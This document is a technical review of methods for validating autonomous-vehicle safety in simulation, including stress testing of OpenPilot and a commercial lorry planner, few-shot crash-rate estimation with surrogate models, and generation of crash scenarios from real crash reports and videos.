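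A follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), describes an attempt to train one network on all four directions. Failures involving cars from the north dominated the training data, and the network failed to capture the rest. But even a perfect sampler would generate mostly northern failures. If cars came from each direction equally often, 87 per cent of all failures would involve a car from the north and only 0.2 per cent a car from the south, or about 2 in a sample of 1,000. To study the rare kinds, a tester has to sample each direction separately, and then needs each direction's failure probability to combine the samples in the right proportions.

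### Rain and sunlight in a commercial system

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. They connected it to a simulator that produced camera images, so the tests included perception. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds on a highway with five other vehicles and varying weather. A run failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

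They found failures with multilevel splitting and then trained a *normalising flow* on them. A flow is another kind of generative network, but it can readily calculate the probability density of each run it generates, so they could use it as a proposal in importance sampling and weight each failure. The flow generated the most dangerous events about 1,000 times as often as crude Monte Carlo. They estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 runs, or one every 1,250 miles.

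The failures fell into four groups, each combining direct sunlight or rain with a low or high speed difference between the vehicles. In one of the sunlight crashes, the blinded perception system correctly output a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planner gave that uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car. Testing the perception system or the planner alone would have missed this fault.

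Under the researchers' model, the median rain failure was twice as likely as the median sunlight failure. Rain did not necessarily cause twice as many failures, since that also depends on how many different failures each group contains. The simulated system lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot use, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes.

### A commercial lorry planner

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published tests of a more advanced commercial system, a planner for self-driving lorries. The researchers came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which supplied the planner. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry on a highway while errors distort the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

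$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x+1,\qquad \sigma_y=0.00625\,y+0.2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the vehicle along and across the road. At a distance of 20 metres along the road, the typical error in that direction is 1.4 metres.

These numbers are a specification, not measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the specification would make errors no larger than these, so the lorry should be at least as safe with it. That holds only if smaller errors are always safer, and it ignores how long errors last. As in the crosswalk tests, the model draws a new error at every time step, so the average of ten errors, each with a spread of 1.4 metres, has a spread of only 0.44 metres. A sensor with a smaller error of 0.7 metres that lasted for all ten steps would mislead the planner more.

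None of the 2,000 crude runs ended in a collision, but by the zero-failure bound the failure probability could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, or one collision in 670 cut-ins. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1 per cent of its runs, at least 260 times as often. This gap is a good reason to doubt that results for that model apply to commercial planners.

The researchers then trained adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling with 1,000 runs each.

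| | Crude Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs after training | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical closing speed at impact | – | 12.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Neither percentage is a failure probability, and even the lower one is about 20 times the upper limit from the crude test. Unlike Norden and colleagues, the researchers didn't weight the collisions by their likelihood ratios, and the densities needed to do so are harder to get from a diffusion model than from a normalising flow.

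Finding the planner's collisions took more runs than the table shows. Before the main test, the researchers tried 15 settings for adaptive stress testing, with 300 runs for each, or 4,500 additional runs in total. Still, finding collisions that 2,000 crude runs had missed is a success for both methods.

### Why the search for likely failures found unlikely ones

Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, yet the collisions it found involved much less likely errors than those from diffusion sampling. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the score sums log-densities over every step until the collision. At 20 metres, even an ordinary pair of errors adds about −1.6 per step, so a later collision gets a lower score. It is still plausible, given how the two methods work, that diffusion sampling finds the more likely failures.

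Diffusion sampling starts with ordinary errors and moves away from them only as far as its training data allow. Adaptive stress testing first has to learn to cause a collision, because its reward includes a large penalty for every safe run. In the tuning runs, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with collisions from 72 to 96 per cent, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. The main test used a penalty of 5,000.

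The search had probably not finished either. Its learned errors pushed the vehicle's apparent position right and then left, although only the leftward push was needed for the collision. Under a bell curve centred on zero, an unnecessary push makes a run less likely, so a fully trained search should have removed it. The comparison shows how far each method got in 1,000 runs, and longer training could change the ranking.

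Diffusion sampling also had little training in the lorry test, with two rounds of 500 runs, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 10,000 runs per round and at least 50,000 in total. With so few runs, nine collisions are weak evidence of how common each type of planner failure is relative to the others.

### Unavoidable collisions

Warner and colleagues classified four of those nine collisions as unavoidable and five as planner failures. A collision counted as unavoidable if the deceleration needed to prevent it rose above 7 metres per second squared, roughly the hardest the lorry can brake. For a vehicle ahead at constant speed, the deceleration needed is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

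However, the required deceleration also rises when a planner brakes too late. A lorry closing at 10 metres per second needs to decelerate at only 2.5 metres per second squared if it brakes when the gap is 20 metres, but at 7.1 if it waits until the gap is 7 metres. On average, the time to collision dropped under 1.5 seconds when impact was still 2.24 seconds away, whereas the required deceleration passed 7 only 0.23 seconds before impact. The lorry may therefore have had time to prevent some of the four "unavoidable" collisions. The researchers could test this by rerunning each one without the position errors to see whether the planner still crashed.

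### Grouping failures by their principal components

A failing run contains two position errors for every time step, which is too much for an engineer to compare across hundreds of runs. *Principal component analysis* finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences between runs. Suppose the errors over three time steps are (0, 1, 2) in one run, (0, 2, 4) in another and (0, 3, 6) in a third. Every run is a multiple of (0, 1, 2), which is the first principal component, so one number per run describes all the differences. Real runs need more components, each explaining a smaller share of the variation than the one before.

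Warner and colleagues applied this analysis to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They sorted the resulting components into three groups with a standard clustering method and converted each group back into a sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences, the planner crashed in every scenario they tried. The trained search also caused a collision in all 200 runs when they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away.

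The replays show that these collisions don't depend on one finely tuned sequence of errors. An engineer can use the three sequences as regression tests to check whether a new version of the planner still crashes. The sequences are weak evidence of how many kinds of failure the planner has, because adaptive stress testing tends to find variations on a single pattern, as Warner and colleagues warn. The nine collisions from diffusion sampling would be a more representative starting point, but they are too few to group.

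The analysis is also less informative about causes than it may seem. Warner and colleagues find that errors along the road vary more than errors across it, and infer that they affect cut-ins more. But their noise model already makes errors along the road about six times as large at 20 metres, so we would expect them to vary more whether or not they matter more. They also use the size of each component at each time step to identify the most sensitive moments. But if every crash in the example above also required an error of exactly 3 metres in the first step, that error would be the same in every crash, so the components would not include it. A more direct test would be to remove the errors from one time step at a time and see which collisions disappear.

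### Limits of the lorry study

The results cover one manoeuvre in one simulator and one kind of error. The tests used position errors in place of the perception system, so they could not reveal a fault like the one in OpenPilot, where the planner did not act on a warning from perception. The tests also left out errors in speed or heading and undetected vehicles. Warner and colleagues did not examine whether the collisions would occur on a real road.

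Three of the nine authors work for Torc, which also helped fund the research. Outsiders could hardly have tested the planner without the company's help, and they can't easily repeat the work. The OpenPilot study is easier to repeat because its authors, who had no connection with Comma AI, tested publicly available software. No later study appears to have applied either method to another company's planner.

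## Estimating a crash rate from five to twenty tests

Even the small lorry study used thousands of simulator runs, far more than the ten or so that few-shot testing allows. Suppose a car crashes in 2.97 of every 1,000 cut-ins. If a laboratory draws ten cut-ins from the natural distribution, it has a 97 per cent chance of seeing no crash and reporting a rate of zero. Otherwise, it reports a rate of at least one in ten, which is about 34 times the true rate. Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem, since even the favourable example earlier needed about 270 runs.

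Li and colleagues responded by replacing random sampling with a small set of cut-ins chosen in advance. They put every car through the same cut-ins and combine the results using fixed weights. A car that behaves the same way each time will always get the same estimate. This removes the variation due to chance, but the estimate can still be wrong, and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

### Letting one cut-in stand for many

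Each test represents all the cut-ins that are more similar to it than to any other test. Its weight is the share of ordinary cut-ins in that group, so the weights add up to 1. With $y_i = 1$ for a crash in test $i$ and $y_i = 0$ for a safe run, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{x\in C_i}p(x)$$

where $C_i$ is the group of cut-ins that test $i$ represents. In their first paper, Li and colleagues measured similarity by how close two cut-ins are in gap and closing speed. The table shows an invented example with five tests.

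| Cut-in | Weight | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99.5% | Safe | 0 |
| Fairly tight | 0.2% | Safe | 0 |
| Tight | 0.15% | Crash | 0.15% |
| Very tight | 0.1% | Crash | 0.1% |
| Extremely tight | 0.05% | Crash | 0.05% |

The estimated crash rate is 0.3 per cent. If a car that avoids a crash in one of these cut-ins also avoids one in every gentler cut-in, only six estimates are possible: 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 100 per cent. Two cars that crash in the same tests get the same estimate, even if one has a much higher actual crash rate. The tester therefore has to choose cut-ins that distinguish between the cars likely to be tested, which requires knowing roughly how severe a cut-in must be before those cars crash.

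### Surrogates and the worst-case error

That idea comes from surrogate models. Li and colleagues used four versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, from cautious to aggressive. They can simulate each surrogate in every cut-in and work out its true crash rate, so they also know how wrong any proposed set of tests would be for it. They then look for the set with the smallest worst-case error:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \max_{m\in\mathcal M}\ |\hat\mu_m-\mu_m|$$

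Here $\mathcal M$ contains the four surrogates and all their mixtures. In a mixture, the chance of a crash in each cut-in is a weighted average of the surrogates' results. For example, an equal mixture of two surrogates has a 50 per cent chance of crashing in any cut-in where only one of them crashes.

The search has to check only the four surrogates, even though there are infinitely many mixtures of them. If overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative, a mixture's error is the weighted average of the surrogates' errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The search starts with a random set of tests and gradually adjusts their gaps and closing speeds to reduce the worst-case error.

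### Learning which cut-ins are alike

Two cut-ins that differ by only a metre can end differently if only one is within the range where cars crash. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the fixed measure of similarity with a neural network.

The network converts each cut-in into a list of learned features and measures similarity by how close those features are. It also divides each cut-in among the tests, so a cut-in might count 70 per cent towards one test and 30 per cent towards another. A test's weight is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by how common that cut-in is in ordinary traffic.

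Training the network and choosing the tests at the same time would be difficult, so the researchers first trained the network on many randomly drawn sets of tests to reduce the worst-case error for the surrogates. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the best set. Most of the chosen tests were near the gaps and closing speeds at which the surrogates begin to crash, and only a few were in the much larger region of safe, common cut-ins.

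### Results for three simulated cars

The experiment used cut-ins with gaps of up to 90 metres. Like the surrogates, the three tested cars were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, but with different settings. The table shows the average relative error with ten tests. The "coverage" column is for the first paper's method and the "similarity" column is for the neural network. Uniform sampling spreads the tests evenly over the possible gaps and closing speeds.

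| True crash rate | Natural sampling | Uniform sampling | Coverage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.97\times10^{-3}$ | 194% | 97% | 36% | 20% |
| $1.42\times10^{-3}$ | 197% | 100% | 40% | 27% |
| $6.64\times10^{-4}$ | 199% | 116% | 75% | 31% |

The similarity method did best for all three cars. With five tests, its average errors were 24, 42 and 35 per cent, and with twenty they were 13, 14 and 23 per cent. When the researchers repeated the search 1,000 times from different random starts, 99 per cent of the ten-test sets had errors below 36, 59 and 60 per cent for the three cars. For the coverage method, the corresponding limits were 72, 164 and 266 per cent.

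Natural sampling is a weak baseline, because always reporting a crash rate of zero would give an error of only 100 per cent. An informed guess without any tests is a better one. The surrogates' crash rates run from $4.62\times10^{-4}$ to $4.90\times10^{-3}$, with a midpoint of about $1.5\times10^{-3}$ on a logarithmic scale. Guessing that midpoint for every car gives errors of 49, 6 and 127 per cent, an average of 61 per cent. The average error is 50 per cent for the coverage method and 26 per cent for the similarity method. The similarity method's ten tests therefore add information, but much of the coverage method's apparent accuracy comes from knowing the likely range in advance.

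The relative errors also tend to be larger for safer cars. The search minimises the absolute error, so an error of $10^{-4}$ counts the same for every surrogate, although it is 2 per cent of the highest crash rate and 22 per cent of the lowest.

The first paper gives the crash rate of its tested car as $3.0\times10^{-4}$, which is probably a misprint for $3.0\times10^{-3}$. It reports an average error of $1.06\times10^{-3}$ with ten tests, and the second paper reports almost the same error, $1.07\times10^{-3}$, for the same method and a car with a crash rate of $2.97\times10^{-3}$. A commuter who met five cut-ins a day would crash about every ten weeks at the higher rate and about every two years at the lower one. Both rates are far too high for a system ready for public roads.

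### What the error bound covers

For one set of ten tests, Li and colleagues calculated a worst-case error of $1.49\times10^{-4}$. They checked this bound on 1,000 mixtures of the surrogates, and every error was within it. The largest relative error for the mixture with the lowest crash rate was 32 per cent. This check confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about real cars, because the mathematics already guarantees the bound for every mixture.

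A real car is unlikely to be one of these mixtures. In the experiment, a car either always crashes in a given cut-in or never does, so it can match a mixture exactly only if it crashes in the same cut-ins as one of the surrogates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled mixtures are not realistic cars and that their three test cars are hard to represent as mixtures.

When the researchers searched for tests using only the worst-case error, the average errors for those three cars were $5.6\times10^{-4}$, $3.9\times10^{-4}$ and $2.1\times10^{-4}$, all above the bound. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those searches may have ended with worse test sets than the one with the published bound. Still, the tested cars used the same driving formula as the surrogates, and a commercial system would probably resemble the surrogates much less.

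The bound is also too loose for a very safe car. If a car crashed in one of every 10 million cut-ins, an error of $1.49\times10^{-4}$ would be about 1,500 times its true crash rate. Surrogates with much lower crash rates might give a tighter bound, but the experiments didn't include any.

### A car that passes every test

If a car passes all ten tests, which is the result a regulator would most like to see, every term in the sum is zero and so is the estimate. The guarantee doesn't apply to this result. Every mixture has a crash rate of at least $4.62\times10^{-4}$, and the estimate for a mixture can be wrong by at most $1.49\times10^{-4}$, so no mixture can have an estimate below $3.13\times10^{-4}$. An estimate of zero therefore shows that the car is not one of the mixtures. It may be safer than all the surrogates, or it may crash in situations that the tests don't include.

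If ten runs drawn at random from ordinary traffic all end without a crash, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below 26 per cent. Ten chosen tests don't support even that conclusion without further assumptions. Under the monotonicity assumption of Arief and colleagues, the tester could use the total probability of all the cut-ins not yet cleared as an upper limit, but real driving software may not satisfy that assumption.

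Random variation in the car's behaviour causes another problem. Suppose the car in the five-test example crashes in 1 per cent of gentle cut-ins because it fails to detect the other vehicle, but otherwise never crashes. Its true crash rate is about 1 per cent. Yet 99 times out of 100, it passes all five tests and its estimated crash rate is zero. The other time, it fails the gentle cut-in and the estimate is 99.5 per cent. Repeating each test many times would help, but the tester has only a few runs.

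Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that over 90 per cent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, a test set drawn mostly from near the surrogates' crash boundary may include too few of the ordinary situations where many crashes happen.

### The zero-error theorem

Li and colleagues also prove that for any car, some set of weights makes the estimate exactly right. The proof assumes that the car's true crash rate lies between its lowest and highest test results, so some weighted average of those results equals the true rate. For example, if a car with a crash rate of 0.00297 passes one test and fails another, giving the failed test a weight of 0.00297 makes the estimate exact.

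The tester would have to know the crash rate to choose that weight. A car with half the crash rate could pass and fail the same two tests but need half the weight, so no fixed set of weights can be right for both cars. The proof's assumption also fails if the car passes every test, because every weighted average is then zero but the true rate may not be. The theorem shows that a weighted sum can represent the right answer, but it doesn't show that training on surrogates will find the weights.

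### Allowing for errors in the surrogates

Both papers include an allowance for a car that differs from every mixture. They split the car's behaviour into the behaviour of some mixture and a remaining difference, $\Delta$. The error is then at most

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le B+|\hat\mu_{\Delta}|+|\mu_{\Delta}|$$

where $B$ is the worst-case error for the mixtures, $\hat\mu_\Delta$ is the effect of the difference on the test score and $\mu_\Delta$ is its effect on the true crash rate.

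$\hat\mu_\Delta$ is unknown before the test, so Li and colleagues approximate it by checking how much a surrogate's results vary among the cut-ins that each test represents. If the surrogate passes the chosen cut-in but crashes in many similar ones, that cut-in is a poor representative, and the search moves away from it. With ten tests, accounting for this variation barely changed the average errors, but it reduced the 99 per cent limit from 79 to 60 per cent for the safest car and by 2 or 3 percentage points for the other two.

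The search leaves out $\mu_\Delta$ because the choice of tests can't change it. Suppose the car fails to detect motorcycles, which causes a crash in one of every 1,000 cut-ins, while all the surrogates detect every vehicle. The problem doesn't show up in the surrogates' results, so the allowance doesn't account for it. The true crash rate is $10^{-3}$ higher, nearly seven times the published bound. A valid bound would need an upper limit on $\mu_\Delta$, and finding one is about as hard as solving the original problem.

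### Preparing for a known test

A fixed set lets a regulator put every car through the same tests and compare the results, but once the regulator publishes the set, developers can prepare for it. In the five-test example, a developer who adjusted the software to pass the tight and very tight cut-ins would reduce the score from 0.3 to 0.05 per cent. If the adjustment worked only for gaps within a metre of the two tested, the true crash rate would hardly change.

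The regulator could keep the tests secret or draw one of many optimised sets on the day of the test, since the 1,000 searches suggest that many usable sets exist. Different cars might then face different sets, which could account for part of the difference between their scores. The regulator could also add a few unannounced cut-ins close to the published ones to check whether a car had been tuned only to the published ones. The experiments used fixed simulated cars, so they don't show how well these measures would work against a developer who is trying to pass.

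### Letting each result guide the next test

Another approach is to build the surrogate from the tested system's own results. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested scenario from nearby tests. Its uncertainty grows with distance from those tests. Each round adds three tests:

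1. The scenario with the most uncertain prediction, with some preference for common scenarios.
2. A scenario on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, again with some preference for common ones.
3. A random scenario from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to how common it is in ordinary operation.

The model then updates its predictions, and the process repeats. If the system always gives the same result in the same scenario, the final estimate is the share of ordinary operation that falls in the predicted failure region.

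In three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true value after 999 tests. Another comparison used only 90 tests, which is closer to a track budget, on a problem with two separate failure regions. The average error was 3.6 per cent with all three rules and 94 per cent with only the boundary rule, which tends to keep testing around the first failure region it finds.

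The researchers also tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing. It missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, which varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, but most of the images were deliberately difficult. The estimated failure probability in ordinary approaches was 0.58 per cent, and it changed little after about 400 images. The true value was unknown, so the estimate could not be checked against it. Crude Monte Carlo would have needed about 17,000 images to produce roughly 100 failures, enough for a standard error of about 10 per cent of the estimate.

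This approach can correct a poor initial model because each result comes from the system itself. But it needs far more than ten tests, and Li and colleagues argue that results from so few tests add too little information to greatly improve the choice of later ones. It can also miss a small failure region between the tested points. The published version calculates the estimate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. An equally fine grid for six variables would have about 16 quadrillion points, so a scenario with that many variables, such as a busy junction, would need a different calculation.

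### Using a surrogate to correct the result afterwards

A surrogate can also improve the estimate from a random test that has already finished. Suppose a car crashes in 0.40 per cent of the sampled cut-ins. The surrogate crashes in 0.36 per cent of the same cut-ins, but its true crash rate is 0.30 per cent. The sample was probably more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so the tester subtracts the surrogate's excess of 0.06 percentage points from the car's estimate, giving 0.34 per cent. Statisticians call the surrogate's result a *control variate*.

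Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to importance sampling in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. They tested overtaking scenarios of up to 20 seconds, in which a car in the next lane can cut in at any moment. Several surrogates helped decide how dangerous to make the traffic, and each provided its own corrections. Ten surrogates over 10 seconds, with ten decisions a second, would give about $10^{102}$ possible corrections, so they used only the critical moments in each run. They grouped runs by the number of such moments and fitted the size of each correction to the results.

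To reach a relative half-width of 30 per cent, the test needed 121 million runs in natural traffic, 6.76 million with importance sampling alone and 592,000 after the correction. The correction reduced the number of runs by a factor of 11 compared with importance sampling alone. This factor averaged about 7 over 200 shuffles of the results, and about 10 across 12 other settings of the tested car.

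A poor surrogate does much less harm here than in few-shot testing. If the surrogate has little in common with the car, the correction saves fewer runs, but the estimate stays almost unbiased. In few-shot testing, the same mismatch biases the estimate, and repeating the same tests won't remove the bias.

This protection requires many runs. If a car and its surrogate give different results in one of every 1,000 ordinary cut-ins, ten random cut-ins have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing any difference. With so few tests, the tester relies almost entirely on the surrogate.

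### Reusing failures from an earlier version

A developer who tests every update already knows how the previous versions failed. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses that knowledge to speed up the search for the most likely failure. The method combines the neural networks trained on earlier versions with a new one that learns from scratch, and another small network sets the weight given to each in each situation.

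In one test, a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model approached a crossing pedestrian. The car had a blind spot, which the researchers narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. Reusing the earlier networks reduced the number of training steps by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Retraining only the last layer of the previous network often gave worse results than training from scratch, even with the same number of steps.

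The search still had a budget of 3 million training steps, so even a tenfold reduction doesn't make it practical on a test track. The failures it finds could be good candidates for the ten track tests, but passing those tests would show only that the update fixed those failures. An update can also introduce a new failure, which is why the method keeps a network that learns from scratch.

Earlier versions of a car's software could also serve as surrogates in few-shot testing, since they probably resemble the new version much more closely than a general driving formula does. Neither few-shot paper tested this, and such a surrogate would still miss a failure that appears only in the new version.

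### Testing a complete driving system

Nobody appears to have published a few-shot crash-rate estimate for a complete driving system, on a track or in simulation. The published experiments use a cut-in with two variables, and Li and colleagues say that the similarity calculation takes more computation as the number of possible scenarios grows. With more variables, each of the ten tests must also represent a more varied group of situations.

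Liu and colleagues instead propose using fixed scenarios to check that a car has basic skills, much like a driving test for people. A separate test in randomly varying simulated traffic then estimates the crash rate. They argue that fixed scenarios alone are not enough for that estimate, partly because neural networks can behave unpredictably.

Autoware would be good for testing the few-shot method because researchers can measure its crash rate directly. *TeraSim* reports $4.16\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile for Autoware's planning software, which received perfect information about its surroundings, based on about 6,000 simulated runs over 936 hours. A researcher could measure the crash rate in cut-ins alone, then compare it with the estimate from a ten-test set built without any Autoware results. Repeating this with several versions of Autoware would show whether the method can also detect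 when an update makes the system safer or more dangerous.

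## Learning from a few recorded crashes and from near misses

A shortage of recorded crashes is harder to work around than a shortage of tests, partly because crash records rarely contain the detail needed for simulation. An investigator's report may include a sketch of two cars colliding at a junction, but not their positions ten times a second. Surveillance video shows how the cars moved, but doesn't provide a map or exact distances. Most precise recordings come from instrumented cars on uneventful drives.

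### Crash reports as simulation scripts

The public files of NHTSA's crash investigation programme contain 32,640 crashes with a diagram and a written description. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *CrashAgent*, used vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to turn these reports into scenarios that a simulator can run. They didn't train the models on crashes. They split the job into smaller tasks and prompted the models to do each one:

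1. Cut the sketch into simple pieces, such as one pair of road edges or one car's position. Ask the model about each piece and combine the answers. If they conflict, answers about the roads override answers about the lanes, and those override answers about the vehicles.
2. Choose a type of road (a single road, an intersection or an interchange) and build it with ready-made tools.
3. Assemble the movements from a list of 42 standard elements, such as a change of lane or speed.
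4. Fill in the numbers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies them and keeps the best versions. It aims to bring the vehicles that collided close together, keep the others apart and preserve the order of the impacts.

On 50 reports, the last two steps produced a collision in 92 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 8 per cent when a model wrote the simulation script directly. But the genetic algorithm is designed to bring the vehicles together, so the high collision rate mostly shows that its search works.

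The scenarios matched the reports less well. In a test on 100 reports, lane counts were right 49.5 per cent of the time, against 40.7 per cent without the road-building tools. The vehicles' relative starting positions were right in just over 60 per cent of scenarios. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 30 per cent of scenarios have both right. A wrong lane count can matter a lot, because an extra lane may give the system under test an escape route that the real driver didn't have.

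Cutting up the sketch raised GPT-4o's accuracy on artificial sketches of single roads from 4 to 36 per cent, but it lowered accuracy in three of the nine combinations of model and road type. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7) are several generations old, so current models might be more accurate.

Interpreting a crash report more accurately wouldn't recover numbers it leaves out. Suppose two cars each start 40 metres from the point where they collide at right angles. They would collide there whether both drove at 10 metres per second or both drove at 20. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 25 metres from 20. The same report could therefore become an easy test or a hard one, depending on which solution the algorithm finds.

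Li, Ding and colleagues also asked a language model which driver was at fault, then changed that driver's behaviour to see whether the crash still happened. They concede that changing the other driver's behaviour could also prevent the crash, so the check can't establish who was at fault. They also warn that language models can invent details and that crash reports may over-represent some kinds of accident.

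### Pretraining on ordinary driving, then adapting to 144 crashes

Developers often train driving software against a simulated car that behaves dangerously. To create one, a program takes a recorded scene, generates many possible paths for a nearby car and picks one using a handwritten score, such as how close the path comes to a collision. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that cars chosen this way are too aggressive to be realistic. RCG, short for Real-world Crash Grounding, instead picks the path that most resembles unsafe behaviour in real crashes. A neural network learns to measure this resemblance in two stages.

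The first stage uses large sets of everyday driving. The network learns to compress each driver's path into a list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the path. A program also labels each path by comparing its risk with the risk of carrying on passively, at constant speed in the same lane:

$$d = \text{risk of the actual path} - \text{risk of carrying on}$$

Suppose a driver brakes behind a slowing car and the program scores the risk at 2, when carrying on would have scored 7. Then $d$ is −5, and the path is labeled safe. If a driver moves into a small gap and the risk is 6, when carrying on would have scored 1, $d$ is +5 and the path is labeled unsafe. Paths with $d$ near zero are labeled neutral. Training pushes the three classes apart in the network's list of numbers, so the network learns to distinguish dangerous paths from safe ones without any examples of crashes.

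The second stage uses 144 crashes that the researchers selected from about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. Off-the-shelf software found and tracked the road users and estimated their distances, which gave approximate paths for 385 of them. The researchers labelled each road user's role and manoeuvres by hand. They then froze the network and trained only small added parts, called adapters, on the crashes. This leaves far fewer parameters to fit to the 385 examples and preserves what the network learned from ordinary driving.

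Of the 117 manoeuvres labelled unsafe, 83 consisted of doing nothing, which suggests why attackers built to ram the system under test are a poor model of real crashes. Many real crashes involve someone who fails to react, and a score that rewards aggression will tend to miss them.

Stoler and colleagues added their network to two existing scenario generators and trained simulated cars on the resulting scenarios. Success rates improved by an average of 9.2 per cent across seven evaluation settings. This is good evidence that the crash data helped with training, but weaker evidence that the scenarios were realistic, since training against unrealistic opponents can also improve driving.

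The 144 crashes can't show how common each kind of crash is, because the researchers left out unavoidable collisions, videos where the tracking software worked poorly and videos with too little footage before the crash. The software probably works worst in rain and darkness, and if so, the network has learned least about crashes in those conditions.

### Borrowing from a small crash library

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, present a system called CrashSim, whose generator never trains on crashes at all. It learns from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 urban scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. The crash data come in only when CrashSim generates a scenario:

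1. A vision-language model receives a bird's-eye view of an ordinary scene, along with statistics on how common each type of crash is. It picks a nearby vehicle and a manoeuvre that could plausibly lead to a collision.
2. A program searches a library of real crashes and near crashes for the best match. It compares the type of interaction, then the event, and then how the two vehicles were moving over 2 seconds.
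3. If the match is close enough, the program copies how the vehicle in the library moved over the next 6 seconds, as 12 half-second steps. Each step is a distance and a change of heading, and the program applies them from the position of the vehicle in the new scene.
4. A diffusion model generates the traffic. A set of penalties steers it towards the copied movement, the timing of the real driver's reactions and a collision, and away from driving off the road.

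A crash recorded on one road can be reused on another by copying the vehicle's movement in each time step instead of its positions. If the driver in the library covered 7 metres in one half-second, 6 in the next and 4 in the one after, the vehicle in the new scene brakes in the same way.

To check realism, the researchers divided the time before each crash into stages. The driver's emergency response took up 32 per cent of that time in real crashes, 22 per cent in CrashSim's crashes, and 12 per cent when CrashSim ran without the library. The library therefore halved the gap with real crashes, but the simulated drivers still spend too little time trying to avoid the crash.

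They also compared the mix of crash types, using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For example, if real crashes were 50 per cent rear-end, 30 per cent at junctions and 20 per cent during lane changes, and the generated ones were 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the distance would be 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the generated crashes would have to change type to match the real mix. Across five broad categories, CrashSim's distance was 0.093, compared with 0.281 without the vision-language model. Lane-change crashes remained too common because the nuScenes recordings contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

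These checks are partly circular. The crash statistics that guide the first step are also used to judge the mix of crash types, and the real reaction times that guide the last step come from the same reconstructed crashes that the generated ones are compared with. Close agreement therefore mainly shows that the generator reproduces the data used to guide it. A stronger test would leave some crashes out of the library and check whether CrashSim generates similar ones.

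With this method, Peng and colleagues built nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. The original dataset has only 1,000 scenes, so many of the new scenarios must share the same stretch of road, and they vary far more in how crashes unfold than in where they happen.

The researchers then ran five planners on both sets. The best and worst planners' normalised scores were only 0.08 apart in ordinary scenes, but 0.58 apart in nuCrash. The planners trained on data mainly had more severe collisions, whereas the rule-based ones became unstable or failed to complete their routes. A planner trained to imitate human driving often braked late or not at all when the car ahead slowed down.

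Each scenario was built around the path the recording car drove, and the same scenario is used to test every planner. A planner that brakes a second earlier than the recorded driver may avoid the crash by luck, or another vehicle may hit it from behind when a real driver would have stopped. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as a future improvement.

### Which of these is few-shot learning

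| | Crash data | Does a network train on crashes? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrashAgent | 32,640 reports available | No | Lanes, positions and collisions in each scenario with its report |
| RCG | 144 crashes, 385 paths | Yes, after pretraining | Driving success after training |
| CrashSim | Small library and national statistics | No | Drivers' reactions and crash types with real crashes |

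Only RCG is few-shot learning in the strict sense, because a network that has learned from ordinary driving adjusts its parameters to a small set of crashes, although 385 paths is a lot for few-shot learning. CrashAgent converts each report separately and does not learn from earlier ones. CrashSim also leaves its generator unchanged, but it uses a few real crashes to produce many new ones, which is the practical aim of few-shot learning.

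When a new kind of crash occurs, CrashSim's users could add it to the library the same day, and it would affect only the scenes that match it. But RCG's adapters would need retraining, and a single crash among 385 paths might barely change them.

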